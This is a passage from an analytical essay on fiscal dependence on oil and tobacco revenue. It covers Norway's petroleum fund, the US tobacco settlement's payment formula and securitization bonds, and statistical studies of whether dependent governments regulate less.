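Norway also earns a great deal from oil and gas, but it keeps that income out of the yearly budget. The state taxes petroleum profits at 78% and owns stakes in many fields and two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. By law, all its net petroleum income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. Parliament then withdraws money from the fund to cover the gap between the government's spending and its other revenue. Under a 2001 guideline, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected real return, which governments put at 4% until 2017 and have put at 3% since. Governments can withdraw more in a recession and should withdraw less in a boom.

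Norway's withdrawal rule limits how much a fall in oil income affects spending. The rule allows a withdrawal of 3%, or 600 billion kroner, from a fund of 20 trillion, roughly its size in 2025. If petroleum income then halved from 700 billion kroner to 350 billion, the fund would receive 350 billion less, and the next withdrawal would fall by 3% of that, or 10.5 billion. Saudi Arabia had no such protection in 2025, when its oil revenue fell by 150 billion riyals and its deficit grew by 161 billion.

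Some dependence remains because withdrawals from the fund pay for roughly a quarter of Norway's government spending, and about 70% of the fund is in shares. If those shares fell by a fifth, a fund of 20 trillion kroner would lose 2.8 trillion, and the permitted withdrawal would shrink by 84 billion, eight times the effect of halving petroleum income for a year. Norway has replaced much of its exposure to the oil price with exposure to world stock markets, a form of the wealth channel.

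The fund would also make it easier for Norway to stop producing oil, though the country would still lose the income. If it gave up 350 billion kroner of petroleum income every year for ten years, the fund would end up at least 3.5 trillion kroner smaller, and the government would have about 105 billion less to spend each year from then on. The government would have a decade to adjust, but oil workers and suppliers would feel the change much sooner. Alberta set up its own savings fund in 1976 but paid little into it for long periods and spent most of its resource revenue as it arrived.

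### Gross revenue and net benefit

All the shares above are gross, meaning they include an industry's payments to the government but not the costs it imposes. One cost of oil revenue is the depletion of the oil. A government that sells a barrel has exchanged an asset for cash, so treating the whole price as income makes the budget look healthier than it is. Norway's fund corrects for this by turning the oil into another asset. The main costs of tobacco are illness and early death. The South China Morning Post cites a study from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, which found that the tobacco industry harms China's economy more than it helps, despite its record payments.

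By contrast, the best-known attempt to calculate a net figure found a gain for the state. Philip Morris commissioned the consultancy Arthur D. Little to study the effect of smoking on public finances in the Czech Republic. The report, which became public in 2001, estimated the gain at 5.8 billion koruna in 1999. The consultants counted about 20.3 billion in taxes and customs duties, plus about 1.2 billion in savings because smokers who died early no longer needed health care, pensions or housing for the elderly. They then subtracted 15.6 billion in costs, mostly for treating smokers, but also including income tax the dead would have paid, sick leave, fires and the effects of second-hand smoke.

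The Czech study counted savings from early deaths, which caused an outcry, and Philip Morris apologised in July 2001. The moral objection is that the calculation treats a person's death as a gain to the state and gives no value to the years that person loses. By the same accounting, any disease that killed people on the day they retired would count as a benefit to the country. Harold Macmillan had reasoned similarly in 1956, when he compared tobacco revenue with a year of life expectancy. The US Food and Drug Administration's nicotine proposal instead estimates the effect on everyone's welfare, and so counts longer lives as a benefit. The Czech study is misleading if its estimate of the effect on the treasury is read as a measure of welfare.

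The study also measures the effect on the treasury poorly. The net gain came mainly from tax revenue, and would still have been about 4.6 billion koruna without the savings from early death that caused the scandal. But the consultants treated the money spent on tobacco as if it would otherwise not have been spent at all. Czechs who did not smoke would have bought other things, and the tax on those purchases would have replaced much of the 3.5 billion koruna of value-added tax in the total, though little of the 15.6 billion of excise. Healthier workers might also have produced more, which would have brought in taxes beyond the income tax that the consultants counted as lost through early death. If large enough, these corrections could eliminate the net gain.

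A finance minister may still care about the gross figure, because the excise revenue would disappear long before most of the health care savings arrived, and part of those savings would go to hospitals and insurers. The gross share is a better measure of the pressure on the minister, but whether giving in to that pressure would make the country richer is better judged from the net figure.

Neither figure measures whether the money changed any policy. Saudi Arabia's oil share fell by five percentage points in a year, but that does not imply that its government became more willing to leave oil in the ground. Even a consistent link between low shares and strict rules would be ambiguous, because strict rules also reduce revenue. Tobacco supplied 16% of British central government revenue in 1950 and supplies less than 1% of public revenue today. This decline may have made it easier for Britain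 to restrict smoking, but it also occurred because people smoked less, partly as a result of the restrictions.

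## The US tobacco settlement and its bonds in contracts and court records

Unlike a budget, which records what an industry paid, a contract can show in advance what a government would lose if the industry shrank. The records of the US tobacco settlement include both the contract and the documents states later used to sell their settlement payments to investors.

Wisconsin sued the cigarette makers in February 1997, accusing them of conspiring to mislead the public about disease, manipulating nicotine and marketing to children. It sought damages and a court order making the companies stop marketing to children, disclose their research and pay for a public education campaign. *Tobacco Settlement and Securitization and Repurchase Transactions* (Wynn and Drilias, 2019), a paper for the state's legislators, reports that the court dismissed the suit after Wisconsin joined the Master Settlement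 Agreement (MSA) in November 1998. Like the other states, Wisconsin gave up nearly all its claims over the companies' past conduct. It also gave up any future claim for money arising from the ordinary use of cigarettes, including the cost of treating smokers. The release also applies to claims by counties and cities, but smokers can still bring class actions.

In return, the companies promised yearly payments with no end date and accepted limits on their marketing, including bans on cartoon characters and most outdoor advertising. They also closed an industry association called the Tobacco Institute and paid for a foundation to reduce youth smoking. They promised not to oppose certain laws, such as limits on vending machines and a ban on packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes. Wynn and Drilias list nine kinds of law that this promise covers. The list doesn't include higher cigarette taxes or bans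 on smoking at work, though both would probably reduce sales more than most of the measures on it.

The agreement, which the National Association of Attorneys General oversees, lists three aims for the states: to reduce youth smoking, to promote public health and "to secure monetary payments". The last is direct evidence that the states wanted money, but not that they wanted people to keep smoking, since they had sued partly to recover costs they had already paid. The states had a stake in future sales because of how the parties agreed to calculate the payments.

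### The payment formula

The agreement sets a base payment for each year, which rose from $4.5 billion in 2000 to $9 billion from 2018 onwards. The companies also made separate payments until 2003 and again from 2008 to 2017. An independent auditor adjusts the base payment, mainly as follows:

P = B × (1 + i) × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − v)] × (1 − s)

P is the total payment to the states and territories in the agreement, and B is the base payment. The inflation adjustment, i, compounds every year at 3% or the rise in consumer prices, whichever is greater. The volume, v, is the number of cigarettes the original companies shipped in the previous year, as a share of the 475.7 billion they shipped in 1997. The last term, s, is a deduction for Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas, which had settled separately.

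The 0.98 factor slightly reduces the effect of falling sales on the payment. Runde and Loppnow (2001), in *Discussion of Tobacco Securitization*, an earlier paper for Wisconsin's legislators, explain that the payment falls by 98% of the percentage drop in shipments. If shipments had been exactly half the 1997 level, the payment for 2018 would have been about $7.3 billion.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
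|---|---|---|
| Base payment for 2018 | | $9.00 billion |
| Add inflation of 79.02% since the agreement | × 1.7902 | $16.11 billion |
| Reduce by 49% because shipments have halved | × 0.51 | $8.22 billion |
| Deduct 11.07% for the four other states | × 0.8893 | $7.31 billion |

Wisconsin's share of 2.07% would have come to about $151 million. Actual shipments in 2017 were lower, at 44% of the 1997 level, and the same calculation gives Wisconsin about $134 million. It received $124.7 million. The calculation omits several other adjustments, and the companies were withholding some of the money in a dispute over one of them. Another adjustment can raise the payments by roughly a quarter of any amount by which the original companies' operating income exceeds its inflation-adjusted 1996 level. The states can therefore gain when cigarette makers become more profitable, even if the added profit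 comes from selling fewer cigarettes at higher prices.

At the 2018 rates, each pack the original companies did not sell cost the states and territories about 59 cents in total. Wisconsin's share of that loss was 1.2 cents, wherever the smoker lived. If the state persuaded its own residents to buy 10 million fewer packs, it would lose about $120,000 in settlement money, in addition to any lost cigarette tax. A federal measure that cut sales by a billion packs would cost Wisconsin about $12 million and all the states and territories together about $590 million.

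The inflation adjustment also offsets a slow decline in smoking. If shipments fall by 3% and the inflation adjustment adds 3%, the payment hardly changes in dollars. Wisconsin received $125.6 million in 2001 and almost the same amount in 2018, although the shipments used to calculate the payments had fallen by nearly half. Scheduled increases in the base payment also helped keep the dollar amount steady, though the money bought less in 2018.

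### Rival companies and county lawsuits

Companies outside the agreement did not have to make payments, so they could sell cigarettes more cheaply. The agreement therefore includes an adjustment for lost market share. If the original companies' share falls more than 2% below its 1997 level, and an economic consulting firm finds that the agreement was a significant cause, the payments to states may fall. A state can avoid its part of the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that makes the outside companies put comparable sums into escrow.

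Every state in the agreement passed such a law, but the companies have often disputed whether states enforced it. Between 2000 and 2017, they withheld $191.3 million from Wisconsin or paid it into a disputed account, mainly because of this adjustment. Wisconsin had recovered only $30.1 million of that by the time Wynn and Drilias wrote.

The state receives payments from tobacco companies, so it has a financial reason to protect those companies from cheaper competitors. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* suggests that the agreement's marketing restrictions and levies may have reduced competition, and notes that the parties arranged them outside the normal political process for taxation. A law that raises the price of cheap cigarettes can protect revenue, but it can also improve health by discouraging smoking. A state's enforcement record cannot show which purpose mattered more to its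 officials.

Another clause can put a state in conflict with its own counties. If a county wins a lawsuit against a tobacco company over a claim that the state has released, the company can deduct the award from its payments to the state. By 2001 several Wisconsin counties had sued the industry and had also sued the state for a share of the settlement. Runde and Loppnow report that the governor's plan to sell the state's payments to investors included a proposed law forbidding such claims against the companies. Both the state's attorney general and the industry asked the court to dismiss the counties' case.

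The state had a clear financial interest in stopping the suit. Regardless of future revenue, it could also argue that it was only keeping its word, because it had signed an agreement that released its counties' claims.

### How a state sells its payments

A tobacco bond is a bond that a government repays from future settlement payments, and issuing one is called securitization. Wynn and Drilias describe how Wisconsin did this in 2002. The state set up a separate body, the Badger Tobacco Asset Securitization Corporation, and transferred the right to 30 years of payments to it. The corporation then sold investors $1.567 billion in bonds, at an interest cost of about 6.5%. It kept $292 million for reserves, early interest and expenses, and gave the other $1.275 billion to the state. The yearly settlement payments then went towards repaying the investors. The state expected the corporation to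 finish repaying them by about 2018, when Wisconsin would start receiving its payments again.

The separate corporation protects the state's other revenue. If the settlement payments could not cover the debt, investors would have no legal claim on Wisconsin's taxes. Investors charge more interest for that risk. New York City sold the country's first tobacco bonds in November 1999. The city's Comptroller finds that it paid roughly 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points more interest on tobacco bonds than on its ordinary bonds, relative to a market benchmark. This was despite the tobacco bonds mostly having similar or higher credit ratings.

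Wisconsin expected to give up $2.52 billion in payments through 2018 and to receive $1.53 billion, or about 60 cents for each dollar, including money left in the reserves at the end. Because a dollar in 2002 was worth more than a dollar in 2018, the state's analysts also discounted all the sums at 6.5% a year, which reduced the expected loss to $41 million.

How the state used the money mattered more. Legislators had expected to put about $570 million into a permanent endowment. Instead, they spent all the proceeds within a two-year budget, transferring $681 million to the general fund and using the rest for regular aid to local governments. Runde and Loppnow had warned in 2001 that spending more of the proceeds at once could produce a "double hit", because later budgets would start with higher spending and lower revenue.

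The New York City Comptroller lists the main uses of tobacco bonds in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Ten of these 14 governments used at least some of the money for budget relief. Washington State's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, objected when the state considered selling payments in 2002. According to a 2014 ProPublica investigation, the state still sold 29.2% of its payments for $450 million, and investors had received $848 million by the end of 2013.

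### Capital appreciation bonds

Some governments raised extra cash with capital appreciation bonds, which defer all interest until the government repays the bond. The unpaid interest is added to the debt and also earns interest. Suppose a government borrows $100 for 40 years at 7.25%. With an ordinary bond, it would pay $7.25 a year and return the $100 at the end, for a total of $390. With a capital appreciation bond, it could pay nothing for 40 years but would then owe about $1,640. If it repaid the bond after 20 years, it would owe about $405.

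Ohio's 2007 bond sale, the largest tobacco deal, included $319 million of these bonds. Their interest rates were 7.25% and 7.5%. Unless Ohio's bond authority repays them early, $6.6 billion will fall due in 2047 and 2052. ProPublica found that nine states, three territories, the District of Columbia and several counties had together raised about $3 billion from such bonds and promised to repay $64 billion.

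The governments did not expect to owe the full $64 billion, because the bonds had a "turbo" feature that directed surplus settlement money to early repayment. Cain (2017), in *U.S. State Tobacco Settlement Revenue Securitizations*, explains that this made the bonds very sensitive to smoking rates. If sales fall faster than expected, there is less surplus, and the debt not repaid early keeps growing. Capital appreciation bonds are also usually last in line for payment. According to California's 2007 offering document, the state's most junior bonds "may never be paid" if consumption fell by 3.5% or 4% a year. ProPublica reported that the annual decline was about 3% to 3.5% by 2014.

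Bondholders are entitled only to settlement payments, so taxpayers do not have to cover the $64 billion. In May 2014 Oppenheimer Funds, the largest holder, valued bonds with a promised payout of some $40 billion at about $700 million. Bondholders can still collect settlement money after a default, so a government that pledged its payments may wait decades to get them back.

### The condition of the bonds

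Most of the trouble comes from forecasts that overestimated smoking. In 2001 Wisconsin and other states were using a forecast that Americans would smoke 204 billion cigarettes in 2042. Shipments had fallen to about 166 billion by 2024, according to the New York City Comptroller. Illinois's Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority also overestimated consumption in its offering document, *Tobacco Settlement Revenue Bonds, Series 2017* (2017), which projected 197.9 billion cigarettes for 2024, about 19% above actual shipments.

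South Carolina borrowed cautiously in 2008. The scheduled costs of its bonds took up less than half of the projected settlement payments, and the state still repaid the bonds on time in 2012 even though payments were lower than forecast. California borrowed much more heavily against its payments in 2007. Cain reports that ten years later, the rating agency S&P rated most of those bonds well below investment grade. Fitch stopped rating tobacco settlement bonds in 2016 because it no longer considered the payments predictable enough.

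New York City has restructured its tobacco bonds twice, in 2006 and 2017, and the comptroller reports that $878.7 million is still outstanding. Since 2006 the city has pledged 37.4% of its settlement payments to bondholders and kept the rest. The 2017 restructuring relied on an estimate of how many untaxed cigarettes made by companies outside the agreement were sold on Native American reservations in New York State to people who weren't tribal members. A legal settlement lets the tobacco companies reduce their payments to account for those sales. The estimate for 2015 was 54.2 million packs, but an independent investigator later put the number at 175 million.

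Payments fell short, and by June 2025 the city's bond corporation had exhausted the reserve for its junior bonds. A December 2024 agreement allows the corporation to use the city's own share of the settlement to pay bondholders until June 2028. The comptroller recommends paying off the whole debt with a new kind of bond that does not rely on tobacco revenue.

### Who loses when cigarette sales fall

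Sindelar and Falba argued in *Health Affairs* in 2004 that selling the settlement payments would reduce the states' conflict of interest. Investors would then lose money when people smoked less, and the state would have less reason to resist measures that reduce smoking. Richard Cordray, then Ohio's treasurer, made the financial case for selling in 2007. He said that smoking bans, tax changes or court decisions might reduce the payments, but that if Ohio sold them "we will shed the risk". His remark confirms that a senior state official saw smoking bans as a threat to revenue, although he was promoting a bond sale rather than deciding smoking policy.

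Whether selling its settlement payments removes a state's stake depends on the terms of the sale. Suppose a state is due $100 million a year, and a fall in cigarette sales cuts this to $90 million.

| Arrangement | State receives before the fall | State receives after the fall | State's loss that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | $100 million | $90 million | $10 million |
| Investors receive $60 million and the state keeps the remainder | $40 million | $30 million | $10 million |
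| Investors receive 60% and the state keeps 40% | $40 million | $36 million | $4 million |
| Investors receive everything until the bonds are repaid | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If investors have first claim on a fixed sum from the settlement payments, the state bears the whole loss when payments fall, until they drop below that sum. The state therefore loses as much from a small fall in smoking as it would have if it had kept all its future payments, even though it has already sold much of that income for cash. In Illinois, for example, the Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority pays its expenses and bondholders and tops up its reserve, then passes any remaining money to the state.

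New York City chose a percentage split in 2006, so it kept most of its exposure to falling sales. The 2024 agreement increased that exposure, because bondholders can now draw on the city's share when their own falls short.

Wisconsin's 2002 sale came closest to what Sindelar and Falba had in mind, since the state expected no settlement income until the corporation had repaid the bonds. The state still had a distant interest in cigarette sales, because higher sales would let the corporation repay the bonds sooner, and the settlement payments would then return to the state.

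In 2009, during another budget shortage, Wisconsin issued $1.53 billion of its own bonds to buy back the settlement payments it had sold. This restored its stake in cigarette sales, and in the words of Wynn and Drilias the state "fully reassumed the risk" of a decline. The purchase provided $309 million for medical assistance that year and $50 million in each later year, but the state gave up larger sums later. Wisconsin must now cover the debt from other revenue if the settlement payments are too small, and in fiscal year 2017–18 it had to provide $2.1 million.

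Investors may also expect a state to help even when it has no legal duty to. Runde and Loppnow cite a National Governors Association paper suggesting that states might feel "politically compelled" to repay bondholders. In March 2014 New Jersey agreed to give up $406 million of its remaining settlement income, starting in 2017, to pay off two capital appreciation bonds early. It received $92 million at once, which it used to help close a budget deficit, so the deal is not proof that the state acted out of loyalty to investors. But the deal did use income that would have gone to the state to back bonds whose risk investors had agreed to bear.

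Illinois's promises to its tobacco bondholders do not prevent it from regulating tobacco, although such promises could in principle discourage a state from doing so. The state promised to collect the settlement payments, enforce its escrow law and not change the settlement in ways that would seriously harm bondholders. The sale agreement expressly leaves it free to regulate smoking, help people quit and raise cigarette taxes. The offering document warns investors that higher taxes, higher minimum purchase ages and restrictions on smoking could reduce their payments.

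Illinois lost some freedom. For example, it could hardly accept much smaller payments in exchange for stricter marketing limits while the bonds remained unpaid. Other states' terms may differ.

Securitization also does not cover cigarette excise taxes, so a state that has sold all its settlement payments still loses tax revenue when its own residents smoke less. Sindelar and Falba's argument is strongest for a complete sale with no state backing, and even then it applies to only part of the state's tobacco revenue. A sale might also affect tobacco control in other ways, and Cain cites a statistical study that links tobacco bonds with lower anti-smoking spending.

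### The Illinois appeal bond and the laws that followed

The 2003 dispute over Philip Morris's $12 billion appeal bond in Price v. Philip Morris shows how a state can acquire an interest in a manufacturer's financial health. Two years earlier, when Philip Morris had nearly half the American cigarette market, Runde and Loppnow had considered what would happen if a tobacco company went bankrupt. If the company closed, its competitors would probably take over its customers and therefore most of its settlement payments. Credit-rating agencies expected a bankrupt company that stayed open to keep paying, because otherwise the states could revive their claims against it.

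By that analysis, the states were more likely to face a delay than a permanent loss, though a delay would still have hurt states that had already budgeted for the April payment.

The attorneys general who asked the judge to reduce the bond cited their states' payments as a reason, but outsiders who file a brief usually have to explain their interest in the case, and a lost payment is an obvious one to name. The brief shows that money was one reason for the request, but not that it was the only reason or that the same officials would have opposed a measure to reduce smoking.

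If selling payments weakened a state's interest in Philip Morris, states that had sold more should have been less likely to sign. California and Washington fit this pattern. California had pledged 56.57% of the state government's share to bondholders in January 2003, two months before the verdict, and apparently did not sign. Washington had sold 29.2% and signed. But New York State apparently did not sign either, although it had not yet sold its payments. Three states are too few to settle the question.

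Legislatures also reduced the threat from large appeal bonds. In 2000, while a smokers' case, Engle v. R.J. Reynolds, was under way, Florida capped appeal bonds for punitive damages in class actions at $100 million. That July, the jury awarded the smokers about $145 billion in punitive damages. Most states later passed their own caps. Runde and Loppnow cite a related kind of law, limits on class-action awards, as one reason analysts had become less worried about lawsuits against the companies whose payments would support tobacco bonds.

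Legislators may cap appeal bonds for every defendant simply because they think a company should be able to appeal a ruinous verdict without first having to find the whole sum, and many people would agree. But Section 104558 of California's Health and Safety Code limits appeal bonds to $150 million for companies in the tobacco settlement and their successors and affiliates, and its stated purpose is to protect the settlement money. The law made it easier for those companies to appeal, but it did not prevent California from taxing cigarettes or restricting smoking.

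The smokers in Illinois never collected their $10.1 billion, because the state's Supreme Court overturned the award in December 2005, ruling that federal regulators had permitted the low-tar labels. The smaller bond therefore cost the smokers nothing, although the attorneys general could not have known that when they asked for it.

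## Statistical studies of whether dependent governments regulate less

The tobacco contracts show how a state loses money when people smoke less, but not whether this made states less willing to reduce smoking. Statistical studies compare many governments to see whether those that depend more on an industry regulate it less.

Two studies cover tobacco in the American states. *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending* (Johnson, Kioko and Abbas, 2013) examines spending on tobacco control, and *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies* (Sloan and Trogdon) examines cigarette taxes. Two others compare countries that produce fossil fuels with those that do not. *Why Do Governments Tax or Subsidize Fossil Fuels?* (Mahdavi, Martinez-Alvarez and Ross, 2022) examines gasoline taxes, and *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019)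 examines climate pledges.

| Study | Sample | Measure of dependence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 46 US states, 2002–2011 | Whether the state had sold tobacco bonds | Yearly spending on tobacco control |
| Sloan and Trogdon | US states, 1990–2002 | Whether the year came after the tobacco settlement | Cigarette tax per pack |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 157 countries, 2003–2015 | Oil and gas production as a share of GDP | Net tax on a litre of gasoline |
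| Tørstad and colleagues | 170 countries, 149 of them in the main analysis | Income from coal, oil and gas as a share of GDP | Ambition of pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement |

### Tobacco bonds and spending on tobacco control

States fund anti-smoking campaigns and help with quitting, and this spending seems to work. *State Tobacco Control Expenditures and Tax Paid Cigarette Sales*, which covers 2008 to 2012, links higher state spending to lower cigarette sales in every model the researchers tried. A state that wanted to protect its tobacco income could therefore quietly cut the budget for these programmes.

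Johnson and colleagues found that states that had sold tobacco bonds spent $5.98 million a year less on tobacco control, after accounting for state finances, incomes, unemployment, the age of the population and lasting differences between states. This gap is large, since the average state spent $13.2 million. But the gap in spending per person was 47 cents on an average of $3.50, and it was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about $1.50 less per person to nearly 60 cents more.

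The two results can differ because large states have more influence on a comparison of total dollars. A cut of $1 per person lowers programme spending by $35 million in a state of 35 million people, but by only $1 million in a state of one million. California, New York, Illinois and Ohio all sold bonds, so the $5.98 million may mostly reflect cuts in a few large states. The per-person figure is better evidence of how a typical state behaved, although the study's conclusion emphasises the dollar total.

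A bond sale is also a doubtful measure of dependence, since it can pass the risk of falling cigarette sales to investors. A state that has sold its payments may spend less on tobacco control simply because it has less money coming in. The study adjusts for settlement payments, but its figures appear to include money that went to bondholders. In those figures, California, which had sold its payments, and Georgia, which is not on the study's list of sellers, both received 75.5% of the amount originally forecast up to 2012. The analysis therefore seems to treat money that investors collected as available to California.

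A shortage of money can also lead a state both to sell bonds and to cut programmes. Suppose five of ten states have a budget crisis and each cuts its tobacco programme by $5 million, while the other five cut nothing. Four of the states in crisis sell bonds, and so does one of the others. The five sellers have cut their programmes by an average of $4 million, and the five non-sellers by an average of $1 million. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of $3 million, even though the bonds had no effect on any programme.

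Johnson and colleagues tried to deal with this by including each state's expected surplus or deficit and its unemployment rate. Spending on tobacco control fell by about $1 million for each percentage point rise in unemployment. But most states must balance their budgets, so a state that sold bonds to fill a gap during a crisis might show no deficit. Sloan, Carlisle and colleagues (2005), in *Determinants of states' allocations of the Master Settlement Agreement payments*, instead examined how state finances, voters, parties and interest groups affected both the decision to sell bonds and the money for tobacco control.

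The bond study also contains more direct evidence on dependence, which is evidence against the idea that it weakens regulation. States spent about 8 cents more on tobacco control for each extra dollar per person they received from the settlement, and about 2 cents more for each extra dollar of other tobacco revenue, presumably mostly cigarette tax. If states were trying to protect their tobacco income, they should have spent less on tobacco control as that income rose.

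That does not prove that tobacco money makes states stricter. Voters who dislike smoking may want both higher cigarette taxes and larger programmes. From 2008 the settlement also paid states extra according to their contribution to the legal case, and the states that contributed most may already have been keener on tobacco control.

Settlement payments depend on national cigarette sales, so they gave a state little reason to cut its own tobacco-control programmes. Cigarette taxes gave it a stronger reason, because it would lose the full tax on every pack its residents stopped buying. Other tobacco revenue was also about twice as large as settlement income in the states studied, at $64 per person a year compared with $31. If depending on tobacco revenue weakened these programmes, the effect should appear mainly through cigarette taxes, but the estimate for that revenue has the opposite sign.

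### Cigarette taxes after the settlement

After adjusting for inflation, smoking rates, party control, taxes in neighbouring states and other influences, Sloan and Trogdon found that state cigarette taxes were 8 cents a pack higher in 1998, and 10 cents higher from 1999 to 2002, than in 1990 to 1992. This was a substantial increase, since the average tax over the whole period was about 40 cents. The published version, Trogdon and Sloan's *Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (2006), also put the increase at about 10 cents. The average tax rose by nearly 90% between 1998 and 2002, so even by their estimate the settlement accounts for only part of the rise.

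By the end of 1998 every state had settled with the tobacco industry, so none could serve as a comparison. Sloan and Trogdon used beer taxes instead, because states had not brought similar lawsuits against brewers. Beer taxes did not change significantly after the settlement, which makes a general move to tax unhealthy products a less likely explanation for the rise in cigarette taxes. Sloan and Trogdon concluded that the lawsuits had weakened the tobacco industry's influence over legislatures.

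Other changes also affected cigarettes but not beer. The public learned more about how the cigarette companies had behaved, partly from lawsuits other than the states' own. The data cover only four years after the settlement, and the largest jump in taxes came in 2002, when a recession had left many states short of money. The analysis also adjusts for the payments each state received. The 10-cent estimate therefore reflects everything else that changed after 1998 and cannot measure how a state responded to receiving more money.

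The result is evidence against the idea that a government with a stake in tobacco treats it leniently in every way. But a government that wanted only revenue would also favor higher cigarette taxes. Sloan and Trogdon found that states with weaker year-end balances had higher cigarette taxes, but found no such pattern for beer taxes.

Smoking bans would be a harder test, because they reduce sales without raising money. The study provides little evidence on them, because by its measure only eight states changed their clean-air laws between 1990 and 2002, and only North Carolina did so after the settlement. States that adopted extensive smoking bans tended to have lower cigarette taxes afterwards, perhaps because legislators treated one measure as a substitute for the other. With so few changes, this could also be a coincidence.

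### State-owned tobacco companies

Evidence on state ownership comes largely from reviews of earlier research, which do not estimate the effect of ownership across countries. Hogg, Hill and Collin (2016), in *State-ownership of tobacco industry*, describe three views. The first is that owning a tobacco company puts a government's economic interests in permanent conflict with public health. The second is that the conflict can ease or worsen depending on how the government is organised. The third, less common view is that a government could change the company's purpose to reducing smoking.

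China's state tobacco monopoly also regulates the industry, whereas Thailand keeps its state tobacco company out of tobacco policy and has much stricter rules. Hogg and colleagues recommend legally separating tobacco control from oversight of the company, which they consider better than selling the company. The contrast makes their proposal plausible, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including their political systems and the size of their tobacco industries, so these two cases cannot show how much of the policy difference comes from separating the company from its regulator.

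Gilmore, Fooks and McKee concluded in a 2011 review that selling more state tobacco companies, which might seem a simpler way to end the conflict, would probably increase smoking. Private owners spend more on marketing, distribute cigarettes more effectively and lower prices, so more people smoke and they start younger. The new owners also lobby against tobacco control, and ignore or overturn existing rules.

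The treasury may also gain less than it expects. Gilmore and colleagues report that buyers have underpaid for the companies by avoiding competitive tenders, negotiated long tax holidays, and been complicit in smuggling that avoids import and excise duties.

These findings are compatible with the idea that ownership makes a government lenient. A government might regulate its own company weakly while the company does little to attract new smokers because it has little competition. If the government sold the company, it would lose the dividends but keep its stake in excise revenue, and it would face a private company with more reason to lobby. Smoking could rise even if health officials had more freedom. A study of ownership therefore needs to measure laws and smoking separately.

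The timing of sales also makes it hard to isolate the effect of privatisation on smoking. The International Monetary Fund has pressed governments to privatise their tobacco companies, and a government that needs the Fund's help is often in financial trouble. It may be cutting health budgets and opening its markets to foreign companies at the same time, and both could increase smoking without any change of ownership.

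### Oil wealth and the price of gasoline

Mahdavi and colleagues measured policy by the price of gasoline at the pump. If a litre costs 60 cents to supply and sells for 90 cents, the government is in effect taxing it by 30 cents. If it sells for 20 cents, the government is subsidising it by 40 cents. The researchers collected monthly prices and removed general sales taxes, which do not make gasoline more expensive relative to other goods. Their measure includes unannounced subsidies and ignores taxes that a government announces but never collects.

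Countries that depended more on oil and gas taxed gasoline less. An additional 10% of GDP from oil and gas was associated with a net gasoline tax about 16 cents a litre lower, after controlling for income, debt and sales taxes. The median country's net tax in early 2015 was 37 cents a litre. All 22 countries that subsidised gasoline for most of the period were oil exporters.

Fuel taxes might also affect how much oil a country produces, or another factor such as weak institutions might affect both. To reduce this problem, Mahdavi and colleagues predicted each country's later dependence from the amount of oil per person it had underground in 1960, which its gasoline tax in 2010 could not have affected. The estimated effect roughly doubled with this method. They also found a negative relationship when they compared each country with itself over time.

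The method works only if a country's oil in 1960 affects its gasoline tax today only through its current dependence. The researchers adjusted for geography, but oil could also have shaped the country's institutions or accustomed its people to cheap fuel. They describe their work as exploratory and make no strong causal claims.

Stable differences between countries accounted for more than 90% of the variation they studied, so the data are more useful for explaining why Kuwait and Germany differ than why either changes its tax. Elections and changes of leader had no measurable effect. Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and Mahdavi (2022), in *Political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies*, reached a similar conclusion about leaders.

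One result does not fit the idea that the prospect of oil money alone lowers taxes. Net gasoline taxes were about 4 cents a litre higher in the month of a giant oil discovery, and they stayed slightly higher for the next six months. But a discovery often takes five to ten years to produce revenue, so this is a weak test of what happens once a government has the money.

A low gasoline tax is also a poor way to protect oil revenue. An exporter that sells a litre at home for 20 cents when it could sell it abroad for 60 cents gives up 40 cents. A government that cared only about oil income would raise the domestic price and export the fuel that drivers no longer bought. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest instead that governments with oil money have less need for fuel taxes, which is close to Beblawi's account of rentier states. Oil dependence can thus lead to weak policy on fuel use even when the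 government does not intend to protect the industry.

### Coal, oil and climate pledges

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge to limit emissions. Tørstad and colleagues took an existing rating that converts each pledge into the level of global warming that would result if every country made a comparable effort. The rating uses whichever of several fairness standards is most lenient to each country. Ratings ranged from 1.2°C for the most ambitious pledges to more than 5.1°C for the least ambitious. The researchers then compared these ratings with each country's coal, oil and gas rent, which is the value of the fuel it produces minus the cost of producing it.

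Coal rent equal to an additional 1% of GDP was associated with a climate pledge about 1°C less ambitious. Coal rent averaged only 0.07% of GDP across the 149 countries in the main analysis, so at most about ten of them could have had coal rents as high as 1%. The result therefore depends heavily on a small group of countries.

Oil and gas had no significant effect in the main analysis. The estimate for oil was precise enough to rule out a loss of ambition much greater than 0.2°C for an additional 10% of GDP in oil rent. Under another rating, which covered 53 countries and also counted whether governments carried out their pledges, coal again had a negative effect and oil had a weak one. Under a third rating, which covered only 28 countries, neither had a significant effect.

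Oil supplies more than half of some governments' revenue, so if lost revenue were the main obstacle to ambitious pledges, oil should matter at least as much as coal. Tørstad and colleagues note that fossil fuels can also discourage climate policy through jobs and lobbying, and their data cannot separate these causes. Jobs could plausibly explain the difference, since coal mining can employ many voters and oil production employs few.

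The lack of an effect for oil may also be due to how countries count emissions. A pledge covers emissions inside a country's borders, and an exporter's customers burn most of its oil elsewhere. Saudi Arabia could reduce its emissions by burning less oil at home, which would leave more to export. A country that burns its own coal would find a strict pledge more expensive to meet. The lack of an effect for oil therefore does not show that oil exporters would accept limits on production.

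Pledges also record what governments promise, which may differ from what they intend to do. Tørstad and Wiborg argue in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* that governments unsure of what they can achieve promise less because they fear the consequences of failing. A government that makes a cautious pledge may be more intent on keeping it than one that makes an ambitious pledge. Elliott studied why some pledges mention fossil fuel subsidies and concluded that international norms, as well as domestic conditions, help explain their content.

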